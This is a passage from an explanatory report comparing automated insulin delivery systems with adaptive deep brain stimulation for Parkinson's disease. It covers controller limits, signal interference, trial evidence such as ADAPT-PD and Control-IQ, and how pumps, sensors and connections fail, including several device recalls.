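| 10:00 | 40, between the thresholds | Holds steady | 1.9 mA |
| 10:10 | Rises above 50 | Increases the current for one minute | 2.1 mA by 10:11 |
| 10:11 | Falls to 45 as the extra current takes effect | Holds steady | 2.1 mA |
| 10:25 | Rises above 50 again and stays there | Increases the current, then stops at the upper limit | 2.3 mA by 10:26 |
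| 10:45 | Falls to 40 as the new pill starts to work | Holds steady | 2.3 mA |
| 10:50 | Falls below 30 and stays there | Reduces the current, then stops at the lower limit | 1.8 mA by 10:55 |

From 10:26 to 10:45, the signal corresponds to more current than the clinician allows, so the patient has to wait for the pill. The upper limit is working as intended, but it leaves the patient with some stiffness or slowness that a higher current might have relieved.

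The current then stays at 1.8 mA until the signal exceeds 50. If the signal settles at 40 after lunch, the current will remain at this lower limit, even though it was 2.3 mA at the same reading at 10:45. A patient whose signal rarely reaches the upper threshold can therefore spend most of the day at the lower limit.

### Signals that come from somewhere else

The controller cannot independently check where its signal comes from. In their review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) write that the only safeguards built into today's devices are limits on the stimulation current, smoothing of the signal and short periods in which the device does not respond. They judge these insufficient against interference from movement or outside sources.

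Another stimulator is one such source. Most systems use one stimulator for both sides of the brain, but some patients have two. The FDA summary warns that a Percept device could pick up the other stimulator's pulses and adjust its own current in response. Stimulation pulses are much faster than the beta rhythm, but a device that samples at fixed intervals can record a fast signal as a slow one, an effect called aliasing. At 250 samples a second, for instance, an unfiltered 235 Hz signal looks like a 15 Hz rhythm, which is within the beta band.

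The current limits would still hold, but the treatment would follow the other stimulator's output instead of the patient's brain activity. If both stimulators were adaptive, each might also respond to the other's changes. ADAPT-PD included only patients with a single stimulator, so it provides no evidence on how often this would happen or how serious it would be. According to the labeling, clinicians should not use aDBS in anyone with more than one implanted stimulator.

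Electrical activity from the heart can also contaminate the brain signal used to control stimulation. *Being Guided by Your Brain or by Your Heart?* (Sousa and Tinkhauser, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man whose stimulator was placed in the left side of his chest so that it would not interfere with his tennis forehand. His recordings contained a signal at about 12 Hz that seemed suitable, but closer inspection showed regular peaks 89 times a minute, which shrank when he raised his arms and moved the stimulator farther from his heart. His heartbeat repeatedly triggered stimulation in single-threshold mode, and in dual-threshold mode the current drifted down while his arms were up.

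Dual-threshold mode smooths the signal over a longer window, which hides individual heartbeats and makes this error harder to see. Long-term recordings don't reliably reveal it either, because heart activity and beta strength both fall at night and rise during the day. Sousa and Tinkhauser therefore suggest watching the live signal in single-threshold mode while the patient raises both arms. Medtronic's *Scientific compendium BrainSense™ Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* acknowledges that heart interference overlaps the beta band and says that implanting the stimulator on the right and using newer electrodes help reduce it.

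Movement can cause a more harmful error, since the device's response may produce more movement. Busch and colleagues describe how this can happen in a patient with dyskinesia. The involuntary movements disturb the recording in a way that looks like strong beta activity, so the stimulator raises the current, which can worsen the dyskinesia. The upper limit stops the current from rising further but does not bring it back to a suitable level.

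The team confirmed in the clinic that interference explained most of the rise in one Berlin patient's signal during walking. They switched to the cleaner signal from the other side of the brain, lowered the upper current limit, and lengthened the onset duration to 3.6 seconds so that brief disturbances would no longer trigger a change in stimulation. The lower current limit mattered because the longer onset would have done little against an hour of continuous dyskinesia.

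Screening patients avoids some of these problems. Eleven of the 68 people in the main ADAPT-PD group had no signal that met the trial's criteria, six of them because of interference. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend cDBS for anyone without a reliable signal. They also advise waiting at least a month after surgery before starting aDBS, because the operation can temporarily suppress beta activity.

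### Stuck at the lower limit

Even a genuine brain signal can lead to poor treatment. Benjamin Stecher, a Parkinson's advocate and aDBS patient, described such a case in *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)*, posted on his site, Tomorrow Edition, on 12 September 2026. Stecher was diagnosed with Parkinson's at 29, according to *Reprogramming the Brain* (Kan, 2024), which includes an interview with him and his neurologist, Alfonso Fasano.

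Stecher had long promoted adaptive stimulation, but for several weeks his device often dropped to the lowest current his clinicians allowed. That level suited him when he was asleep, but he needed more during the day. He became slower than he had been in some time, his speech was more slurred, he shuffled and froze more when walking, and he fell a few times. He then switched back to cDBS, partly because it let him make small adjustments himself.

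According to Stecher, the device reduced the current because it did not detect a strong enough beta signal. This could have happened without the stimulator exceeding a limit or breaking down. Stecher does not give his thresholds or recordings, so several causes are possible. For example, his upper threshold may have been too high, or his beta activity may have changed since his last visit.

A current suitable only for sleep is a reasonable lower limit only if the controller never reaches it while the patient is awake. Under the ADAPT-PD method, the lower limit should control symptoms in a medicated patient who is awake. A higher limit would probably have made Stecher's bad weeks milder.

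One account shows that this failure is possible, and the clinical papers suggest that it is common during setup. Busch and colleagues found the current stuck at one limit or the other in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres at the first follow-up visit for adjustment. In one patient, the current stayed at the lower limit because the team had set the thresholds from a recording in the clinic, where beta activity was stronger than at home. In another, the current on one side stayed at the upper limit for most of the day until the team roughly doubled both thresholds.

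Such problems usually respond to reprogramming. In ADAPT-PD, according to Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, Parkinson's symptoms worsened in 22.6% of patients during setup and adjustment, but reprogramming resolved all but one of the side effects of stimulation in that phase. However, the Berlin patients made an average of almost eight visits before they reached satisfactory settings or gave up on the adaptive mode.

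Good settings can also stop working. In three of the Berlin hemispheres, beta strength drifted over several days, making the thresholds ineffective for a time. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* (Falciglia, Caffi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same drift in four patients with a different stimulator, the AlphaDBS, which varies the current in proportion to beta strength between two thresholds. After every round of programming, the patients' beta activity eventually drifted enough to keep the current at its minimum or maximum for long periods.

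At present, a clinician has to correct this drift in person. Falciglia and colleagues built a model that forecasts a patient's beta activity up to six days ahead and propose using it with a neurologist's assessment to update the thresholds. The current limits would stay in place to protect against a bad forecast.

A simple timer might also catch some of these failures. The MiniMed 780G insulin pump leaves its normal automatic mode after too long at maximum or minimum delivery, but the safeguards that Koeglsperger and colleagues list for stimulators include nothing similar. The timer would need to allow for sleep, when beta activity falls and hours at the minimum are normal. Percept devices store 10-minute averages of the signal for up to 60 days, so a clinician who reviews them can see that a patient has been stuck, but by then the patient may have been undertreated for weeks.

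### Beta activity as a stand-in for symptoms

More broadly, Stecher complains that the field relies too heavily on beta activity. He argues that movement and medication can hide the signal, and that it can fade while symptoms get worse. In a note at the foot of the same page, Fasano replies that aDBS "is able to do more than just detect Beta frequencies" and that clinicians are learning more now that it is on the market.

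The reply is correct but incomplete. The Percept's sensing band does extend below beta, to 8 Hz, but Medtronic itself lists the restriction to 8–30 Hz as a limitation of the system, along with a narrow recording band that can miss a rhythm when its frequency shifts. Fasano also doesn't explain the falls or the low current in his note. His published position is closer to Stecher's than the exchange suggests, because he co-wrote the review by Koeglsperger and colleagues, which concludes that no single signal is likely to be enough for every patient and recommends adding others, such as data from wearable motion sensors.

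The review reports that beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients. Beta may still track how one patient's symptoms change over hours fairly well, which matters more for aDBS because the controller never compares patients. It tracks slowness and stiffness best. Its links with mood, thinking and sleep are weak and inconsistent, so a controller that follows beta cannot reliably detect effects on them.

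In *Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment*, Wilkins, Petrucci and colleagues (2025) explain that beta activity is weaker when tremor is stronger. A controller that follows beta may therefore reduce the current when tremor appears, which could let the tremor grow and beta weaken further. In their laboratory study of seven patients, aDBS controlled tremor about as well as constant stimulation, probably, they say, because the minimum current was high enough to keep the treatment effective.

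The lower limit stops this cycle, just as the upper limit stops the one caused by dyskinesia. Clinicians can make both errors less harmful by bringing the limits closer together, but this leaves the controller less room to adjust stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that dual-threshold mode with a narrow range already behaves much like cDBS.

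## Does automatic adjustment within limits improve treatment?

Automated insulin delivery can clearly help within its limits, since randomized trials in several groups of patients have found large improvements in glucose control. The evidence that adaptive brain stimulation works better than constant stimulation is much weaker, mainly because everyone in the largest trial of it knew which treatment they were getting.

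### Glucose control

Most AID trials measure time in range, the share of time a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They usually also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months.

An early trial assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 or older, to six months with either Control-IQ or a sensor-augmented pump, which includes a glucose sensor but leaves most dosing decisions to the user. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Time with low glucose also fell, and every participant completed the study. Both groups wore a pump and a sensor, so the software is the most likely cause of the difference.

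Later trials in younger people found gains of about the same size. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 randomized trials with 901 participants, including one trial of a DIY system. AID increased time in range by 11.5 percentage points on average and lowered HbA1c by 0.41 points. Time in range rose by 19.7 points at night but only 8.5 during the day, probably because daytime results also depend on how well users handle meals.

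Time below 70 mg/dL fell by only 0.32 percentage points, or less than five minutes a day, so most of the benefit was a reduction in high glucose. The participants knew which treatment they had, but this matters less when a sensor measures the result. Publication bias is a bigger concern, because the pattern of results suggested that small trials with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished. If so, the true gain in time in range is somewhat smaller.

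In type 2 diabetes, the more common form, the body usually still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues published the largest trial of automated delivery in this group, *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2025. They randomly assigned two-thirds of 319 adults who used insulin to Control-IQ+ and the rest to continue their existing insulin treatment. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial was industry-sponsored and every participant had a glucose sensor.

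On average, the participants were 59 years old and had had diabetes for 18 years. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that over 13 weeks, HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with AID and from 8.1% to 7.8% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.8). Time in range rose from 48% to 64% in the AID group.

This trial did not isolate the software as well as the Control-IQ trial in type 1 diabetes did. U.S. Medicine's *Study Finds Beneficial AID Use Beyond Type 1 Diabetes* reports that only 4% of participants had used a pump before, so nearly everyone in the comparison group was still injecting insulin. Some of the benefit may have come from the pump itself. The AID group gained a little weight, but their total daily insulin went down, so better timing rather than more insulin probably explains much of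 the improvement in glucose.

Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, which pooled 10 randomized trials with 786 patients. AID added 22 percentage points of time in range, more than five hours a day. But the trials averaged fewer than 80 patients each, and small trials tend to exaggerate benefits, so the 319-person trial is probably the better guide to what a new user can expect.

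### Severe lows and ketoacidosis

Trials large enough to measure time in range are usually too small to measure how often emergencies happen. The type 2 trial had one case of severe hypoglycemia, meaning a low that requires someone else's help. It occurred in the AID group, and HCPLive (2025) reports that carbohydrates taken by mouth resolved it. About 213 people used AID in that trial for 13 weeks each, or about 53 years of use in total. If a fault in the system caused one emergency in every 500 years of use, a trial of this size would have about a 90% chance of recording no such emergency.

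Patient registries cover far more time. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, followed 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 with type 1 diabetes for a median of 1.6 years at 250 centers in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg. About half used hybrid closed loop and the rest a sensor-augmented pump. The researchers weighted the data to make the two groups as similar as possible at the start. The table gives events per 100 patient-years, equivalent to following 100 people for a year.

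| Event | Closed loop | Sensor-augmented pump | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.81 (1.37–2.40) |
| Severe hypoglycemia | 5.59 | 6.63 | 0.84 (0.69–1.03) |
| Coma from hypoglycemia | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.68 (0.48–0.97) |

If automation caused these differences, 1,000 young people using it for a year would have about eight more cases of ketoacidosis and three fewer comas than they would without it. They would also spend more time with their glucose in range (64% with closed loop, 52% without).

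The pediatric trials also had more cases of ketoacidosis with AID, although there were very few cases overall. Steiman de Visser and colleagues counted eight, seven of them in the AID groups, but their summary states that AID improved glucose "without increasing adverse events". More people in these trials had AID than did not. If AID had no effect on ketoacidosis, at least seven of the eight cases would fall in the AID groups by chance about 9% of the time. This is only weak evidence of harm by itself, but it agrees with the much larger registry study and doesn't justify ruling harm out.

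Other studies found less ketoacidosis with AID:

- *A nationwide 12 month observatory of automated insulin delivery* compared people with type 1 diabetes before and after they started AID. The share who had ketoacidosis fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, and the share who had severe hypoglycemia fell from 4.1% to 0.9%.
- The Diabetes Times' *Early automated insulin may help children with type 1 diabetes, study demonstrates* (2026) describes a study of 9,856 young people at 27 US centers. Those who started AID within six months of diagnosis had lower rates of ketoacidosis.
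- Burnside, Ellis and colleagues, in *Automated Insulin Delivery Is Associated with Reduced Hospital Admissions and Costs*, linked AID to fewer hospital admissions for acute complications among children in Western Australia.

These results don't necessarily contradict the registry's, because the comparisons differ. A before-and-after study also includes the effects of new equipment, training and closer attention from the clinic. Families who obtain AID soon after diagnosis may also differ from those who wait. Karges and colleagues compared AID users with people who already had a pump and a sensor, so their study comes closest to isolating the effect of automation. But they did not assign treatments at random, and clinics may have offered closed loop to patients whose risk was higher in ways the weighting missed.

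A maximum dose cannot prevent ketoacidosis, which results from too little insulin. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found that trial investigators consistently blamed ketoacidosis on a failed infusion set (the tubing and catheter that carry insulin into the body) or on patients not using the device as instructed, rather than on the algorithm. This cannot fully explain the registry result, since both groups wore pumps with infusion sets that can fail. Perhaps people watch their glucose less closely when software normally corrects it. The excess of ketoacidosis with closed loop was largest among young people with an HbA1c of 8.5% or higher, who had 5.25 cases per 100 patient-years with closed loop and 1.53 without.

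Among CamAPS FX users, reported severe lows and ketoacidosis again tended to have different causes. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers more than 8,600 users and over 500,000 days of closed-loop use, with 11 reported cases of severe hypoglycemia and 13 of ketoacidosis. Seven of the severe lows appeared to follow manual boluses that were too large. Six of the ketoacidosis cases occurred while the closed loop was not running, and four involved a failed infusion set. Each kind of event occurred about once per 100 patient-years or slightly less often. The rate of severe hypoglycemia is far below the registry's, but the two groups differed in age and some CamAPS FX users may not have reported their emergencies.

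### The main trial of adaptive brain stimulation

ADAPT-PD enrolled 85 people with Parkinson's disease at 10 centers in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. All already had a Percept stimulator and were stable on cDBS. The main results come from 68 of them, and the other 17 were in a separate group that used directional stimulation. After about a month on cDBS, patients had up to two months of visits to set up and adjust the adaptive modes. Those who found both modes acceptable then used each for a month, in random order and without knowing which was which, while those who found only one acceptable used just that mode.

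The main measure was good "on" time, the hours when treatment controlled the patient's symptoms without troublesome dyskinesia. Patients recorded their state every half hour in a diary for at least three days. A mode counted as successful for a patient if good "on" time fell by no more than two hours a day compared with cDBS. For example, aDBS would still count as successful for a patient who had 12 good hours a day on cDBS and 10.5 on aDBS.

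The table gives the results from the FDA summary for the 45 patients in the main analysis, 30 of whom tried both modes.

| Result | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 35 | 40 |
| Success rate | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Success rate including patients who found the mode unacceptable | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Average change in good "on" time (hours a day) | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Average change in "off" time (hours a day) | −0.7 | −1.6 |
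| Preferred the mode to their earlier cDBS | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |

The FDA treats a change of one hour a day as clinically significant. The average gain met that standard in dual-threshold mode but not in single-threshold mode, where it was 0.6 hours. The single-threshold gain was also no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The lower success rates include everyone who got a mode working. Eight of the 43 patients who tried single-threshold mode found it worse than cDBS or had side effects that interfered with their lives, as did six of the 46 who tried dual-threshold mode. The main analysis left these patients out. Counting them as failures lowers the single-threshold rate from 78.9% of 35 patients to 64.2% of 43. The lower end of its confidence interval drops to 46%, below the trial's original goal of 50%.

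Patients and doctors choosing a treatment need the lower rates, because nobody knows in advance who will find a mode unacceptable. The higher rates apply only to people who have completed setup. Even the lower rates exclude patients whose brain signal was unsuitable.

The success threshold also changed after the trial. Originally, a patient could lose up to one standard deviation of good "on" time and still count as a success, a margin calculated from the trial's own data. FDA reviewers noticed that this invalidated the planned statistical test and made a false positive more likely. A stricter, fixed margin of two hours replaced it, so the change did not make the results look better. But because the change came after the data were in, a formal test was no longer possible, and the FDA treats the success rates as descriptive.

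The older margin may explain why some reports give higher figures. Levinson reports in *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology* that "on" time was no worse than with cDBS for 95% of dual-threshold patients and 87% of single-threshold patients. Both versions of the trial's measure allowed some worsening, so "no worse" overstates the result.

A more serious weakness is that patients knew when they were on aDBS. The diary depends on their own judgment, and people who have volunteered for a new treatment may rate their days more generously. Everyone also had cDBS first, then aDBS after weeks of extra programming visits. A fairer test would have given cDBS as much adjustment, since some patients might have improved on a better constant setting.

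Other measures give little support to the diary results. Average scores for speech, sleep and quality of life hardly changed, and those for movement on a standard clinical examination changed by less than three points on a 132-point scale. Patients also wore a motion sensor on one wrist, but its readings did not correlate with the standard measures. The diary gains may still be real, because clinic scores can miss changes over a day and these patients were already doing well on cDBS, so they had less room to improve.

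Patients' choices are somewhat more persuasive. After the evaluation, 44 of the 45 chose to stay on aDBS. But these patients had already found at least one mode acceptable, and going back to cDBS meant leaving the study. Four patients later left because they preferred cDBS.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (*JAMA Neurology*, 2025), which reports the trial, concludes that aDBS was "tolerable, effective, and safe" in people who had been stable on cDBS. The FDA approved aDBS as an option for carefully selected patients but wrote that the trial's limitations "preclude a definitive conclusion regarding the effectiveness of aDBS over cDBS". The FDA's more cautious reading fits the evidence better. The trial shows that many patients can use aDBS at home without losing much of the benefit they had from cDBS, and it gives some reason to think that dual-threshold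 mode is better for them.

### Side effects during and after setup

In ADAPT-PD, side effects of stimulation were most common while clinicians were still adjusting the device. This table gives the share of patients who had at least one side effect in each phase.

| Phase | Approximate length | Patients | Patients with a stimulation-related adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment and cDBS baseline | 1 month | 85 | 4.7% |
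| aDBS setup and adjustment | Up to 2 months | 70 | 55.7% |
| aDBS evaluation | 2 months | 60 | 28.3% |
| Long-term follow-up | 10 months | 59 | 28.8% |

The jump from 4.7% to 55.7% exaggerates the risk of adaptive stimulation itself. Patients entered the trial on cDBS settings that their clinicians had already refined, and investigators recorded an adverse event whenever a patient's complaint led to reprogramming. Starting cDBS from scratch would also cause side effects, but the trial has no figures for that. Events became much less frequent over time, with 23 in the two-month evaluation and 24 in the next ten months. The last two rows look alike only because these phases differ in length.

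Most of the events were worsening Parkinson's symptoms, dyskinesia or tremor, and 95% had resolved by December 2023. The FDA summary lists two serious events related to the device, a fall and a spinal fracture in the same patient, both after the long-term follow-up. During the study, 40% of patients fell. Investigators judged 93% of the falls unrelated to the device or the stimulation. Falls are common in Parkinson's disease, so this may well be right, but the study had no group that stayed on cDBS for comparison.

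### Blinded and faster stimulation

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports a small earlier trial by Oehrn and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Four men received both aDBS and cDBS in a blinded, randomized crossover trial, so they did not know which treatment they were getting. The researchers first refined the cDBS settings, which made the comparison fairer than the one in ADAPT-PD. Each man named the symptom that bothered him most, and according to UCSF's *Taming Parkinson’s Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (2024), aDBS reduced these symptoms by 50%. Quality of life also improved.

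This is better evidence than ADAPT-PD that adaptive control can beat a well-chosen constant setting, but it comes from only four people. The team also used a different signal. They looked for the best marker in each patient and settled on gamma activity, a rhythm faster than beta, recorded from the subthalamic nucleus or from the brain's surface over the area that controls movement. Gamma is outside the Percept's sensing band, so the result supports adaptive stimulation in general more than it supports the product patients can now get.

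Another UCSF team tested an implanted device in five patients with Parkinson's. The device detects the brain activity that accompanies each step and adjusts stimulation within fractions of a second. *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson's Patients' Every Step* (Krigel, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. UCSF reports that the adjustments improved walking and helped reduce falls. Walking problems are among the hardest Parkinson's symptoms to treat, so even a modest benefit would be valuable. But five patients are too few to establish an effect on falls, because falls vary a lot from month to month.

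### What the trials leave open about the limits

These trials tested whole treatments. In the Control-IQ trials, participants received the sensor, pump, algorithm and limits together, and nobody compared versions with different limits. The results show that the combination works, but not whether the software would work better, or cause more lows, if it delivered 80% of a calculated correction instead of 60%. A trial could succeed even if a limit were stricter than necessary.

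ADAPT-PD compared two modes, but they differed mainly in how fast they reacted, and clinicians set similar limits in both. The lower limit averaged 2.1 mA in each mode, and the gap between the lower and upper limits averaged 0.8 mA in single-threshold mode and 0.9 mA in dual-threshold mode. Both gaps were wider than the 0.58 mA average in the Berlin patients. Nobody knows whether the wider gaps helped, because the two studies differed in many other ways.

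The CamAPS FX study, in which users chose their own glucose targets, comes closest to comparing settings. Higher targets were associated with higher average glucose, less time in range and less time with low glucose. At targets above 120 mg/dL, time in range fell below the recommended 70%. This trade-off is expected, but a target is not a hard limit, and people prone to lows may choose higher targets to avoid them. Four of the 11 severe lows happened at targets below 100 mg/dL, but we cannot tell whether the risk was higher there without knowing how many days people spent at those targets.

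A direct test would randomly assign people to the same insulin system with different maximum doses, but it would have to be very large to measure emergencies. Suppose a looser limit raised severe hypoglycemia by a quarter, from the registry's 5.6 cases per 100 patient-years to 7. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 5,000 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Manufacturers could more easily measure the effect on time in range, but they would still depend on simulations and deliberate sensor errors to study the rare dangers.

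A trial of aDBS could be much smaller, at least for everyday symptoms. Stimulation acts quickly, so each patient could spend a few weeks each with a narrow and a wide stimulation range, in random order and without knowing which one was in use.

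## What happens when a sensor, pump or connection fails?

An insulin system that loses its glucose readings can still deliver basal insulin at a fixed rate, as pumps did before automation. If the system can't deliver insulin, the device has no built-in backup, so the user has to notice the problem and replace the faulty part or inject insulin. Tandem and Insulet recalled pumps in 2026 because insulin was not reaching the body.

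### When the readings stop

A Control-IQ pump normally receives a glucose reading from the sensor every five minutes. If the sensor's radio signal drops out and 20 minutes pass without a reading, the pump stops adjusting the dose and delivers the basal rates the user has programmed. Until readings return, it gives no automatic corrections and doesn't pause insulin to prevent low blood sugar. Automation then resumes without any action from the user.

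The table shows how five systems respond. Its data come from the ADCES comparison, except the 780G's time limit, which comes from Medtronic's support page *Returning to SmartGuard feature*. SmartGuard is Medtronic's name for its automatic mode.

| System | Insulin delivery without sensor data | How long this lasts | How full automation returns | What family can see remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
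| Control-IQ+ | Programmed basal rates | Until data return | By itself | Sensor data only; nothing with a Libre 3 Plus sensor |
| twiist | Programmed basal rates | Until data return | By itself | Pump and sensor data |
| Omnipod 5 | Basal rate set by the algorithm | Until data return | By itself | Sensor data only |
| MiniMed 780G | Basal rate set by the algorithm | Four hours, then programmed basal rates | User enters a fingerstick reading | Pump and sensor data |
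| iLet | Full automation from fingerstick readings the user enters | 72 hours, then no insulin | Sensor reconnects | Pump and sensor data |

A fixed rate keeps ketones from building up, but it does not account for where glucose was heading when the signal failed. If the pump had paused insulin because it predicted low glucose, losing the sensor would restart basal delivery. For someone with a basal rate of one unit an hour and a sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, each hour of restored delivery would eventually leave glucose 40 mg/dL lower than an hour of continued suspension.

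The source of the rate also matters. Programmed rates may be months out of date, and the user may not have noticed because the algorithm was compensating every day. A rate based on recent insulin delivery is probably closer to what the person needs, if the delivery record is accurate.

The iLet has no programmed rates to return to, because its users never enter any. Without a sensor, it continues to automate all dosing from fingerstick readings for up to three days, so the dose depends on the user testing often enough and entering the right number. After that, it cannot deliver insulin until a sensor reconnects. It displays the user's recent daily doses, which can help in planning injections. ADCES calls a backup plan "vital" for anyone who may run out of sensors for more than three days.

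Errors can also occur when automation resumes. In 2025 Tandem recalled Control-IQ+ software that misread glucose trends across a gap in the sensor data and could deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA record lists 85 affected units. Users were told to turn Control-IQ+ off immediately and fall back on their programmed rates.

The last column of the table matters most to parents and to people who sleep through alarms. A parent who follows a child's Omnipod 5 or Tandem pump through the sensor's app can see that readings have stopped or that glucose is rising, but not that the pump has stopped.

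### Readings that arrive on time but are wrong

If the 780G's checks suggest that the sensor is inaccurate, the pump switches to its fixed "safe basal" rate and prompts the user to do a fingerstick test. A sensor that reads steadily too low is harder to detect, because each reading is consistent with the one before it.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors for this reason. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that about three million sensors were affected. When it was published, the worldwide count was just over 700 injuries, about 60 of them in the United States, where none of the deaths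 occurred.

The FDA notice describes harm from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. An automated system can also withhold insulin by mistake. If true glucose is 180 mg/dL but the sensor keeps reading 60, Control-IQ will stop basal insulin. The caps on dose size and insulin on board do not prevent this, because they only limit how much insulin the controller adds. The user may then eat sugar to treat a low that does not exist.

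Libre 3 Plus sensors work with the t:slim X2 (Tandem's larger pump), the twiist and the iLet. But the published injury counts don't separate people on automated systems from people who dosed by hand, so they can't show how often a pump withheld insulin because of a faulty sensor.

A time limit on suspension gives some protection against a sensor that reads falsely low and so stops insulin the person needs. When the Omnipod 5 has withheld insulin for a long time, it issues an alarm to check blood glucose and delivers a fixed basal rate until the user clears the alarm. If glucose really is low, the person receives insulin they should not have, but only at the basal rate, and the fingerstick prompted by the alarm would reveal the low.

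### Lost connections

Losing the phone matters less than losing the sensor in systems whose algorithm runs on the pump. The Omnipod 5 Pod calculates its own doses every five minutes, so it needs a steady link to the sensor. ADCES advises users to wear the Pod and sensor in "line of sight" of each other on the body. CamAPS FX runs on a phone, so if the phone's battery dies, the pump returns to its own programmed rate. The do-it-yourself system OpenAPS has the same fallback.

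Maintenance causes interruptions too. According to a MiniMed guide, neither the pump nor the user's care partners receive sensor readings or notifications during one stage of a 780G software update. Automation then needs a five-hour warm-up. A user can at least choose a convenient time to update and keep a meter nearby.

A connected app can also disrupt a pump while the connection is working. Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app in February 2024. The pump did not need the app to deliver insulin, but software problems in the app drained the pump's battery, which could shut the pump down. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* (2024) puts the number of devices at 85,863. Tandem released a corrected version by 18 March, but the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care Inc Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024)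 reports that some users' batteries continued to run down after they installed it. Tandem released another update in August.

Wireless links also create a cybersecurity risk, which manufacturers have to address when they seek FDA clearance for a connected device.

### A blocked tube or an empty reservoir

A pump typically detects a blockage, or occlusion, from the pressure that builds as its motor pushes insulin into the tube. At a low basal rate, this pressure builds slowly. If the alarm needed two units of trapped insulin to trigger, someone receiving half a unit an hour would wait four hours for it. A more sensitive detector would sound sooner but would also react more often to harmless pressure changes.

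When the pump detects a blockage, it stops delivery and sounds an alarm. The controller cannot get insulin into the body at this point, so the user has to look for a kink or loose connection, replace the infusion set if necessary and restart delivery. An empty reservoir has the same result, but the user gets more notice because the pump tracks the remaining insulin and gives a warning when it runs low.

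Stopping the pump makes sense when the tube is blocked, because little or no insulin is getting through and continued pumping would build up pressure that could release an unplanned dose once the blockage cleared. But if the tube is clear, stopping harms the person by cutting off insulin they were receiving.

According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's notice from 25 November 2026, certain Tandem Mobi pumps could sound an occlusion alarm when nothing was blocking the insulin. The pump then suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. Tandem asked customers to stop using the identified pumps and sent new instructions to users of all other Mobi pumps.

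### Is stopping safe?

A person with type 1 diabetes needs some insulin at every hour, so a pump that delivers nothing is giving a wrong dose, and the error grows for as long as it stays off. An insulin pump therefore lacks the safe "off" state that engineers often rely on in other machines, such as saws and elevators.

If a false alarm stops the pump at 11 p.m. and a person with a basal rate of one unit an hour sleeps until 7 a.m., they miss eight units. With a sensitivity factor of 40 mg/dL per unit, their glucose would eventually be 320 mg/dL higher than otherwise. The factor is only a rough guide over so large a range, and insulin already in the body limits the rise in the first few hours. They could still wake with very high glucose and rising ketones. If the pump had lost its sensor instead, it would have delivered about eight units overnight at the programmed rate.

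Stopping is still the right response to some faults. A pump that is delivering too much insulin has to stop, and a short pause does little harm when glucose is falling toward a dangerous low. Medtronic's low-glucose suspension stops insulin at once but resumes it automatically within two hours. The Mobi's occlusion alarm had no such time limit, so insulin stayed suspended until someone responded.

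A pump could instead keep the alarm sounding and retry a small amount of insulin after a few minutes, stopping fully only if the pressure rose again. This would help with brief false alarms. If the blockage was real, however, each retry would add pressure, and the software would overestimate insulin on board if it counted the trapped insulin as delivered. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are false, and the recall notice does not include that figure.

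Two earlier Tandem recalls raise the same issue. In both, the pump stopped insulin delivery after registering a fault, real or false, in a part that does not deliver insulin. According to AdaptHealth's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), the t:slim X2 checks its speaker by measuring the electric current through it. A current outside the expected range triggers an error called Malfunction 16, and some speakers had a wiring fault that triggered it more often. The error stops insulin delivery and leaves the pump inoperable, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice.

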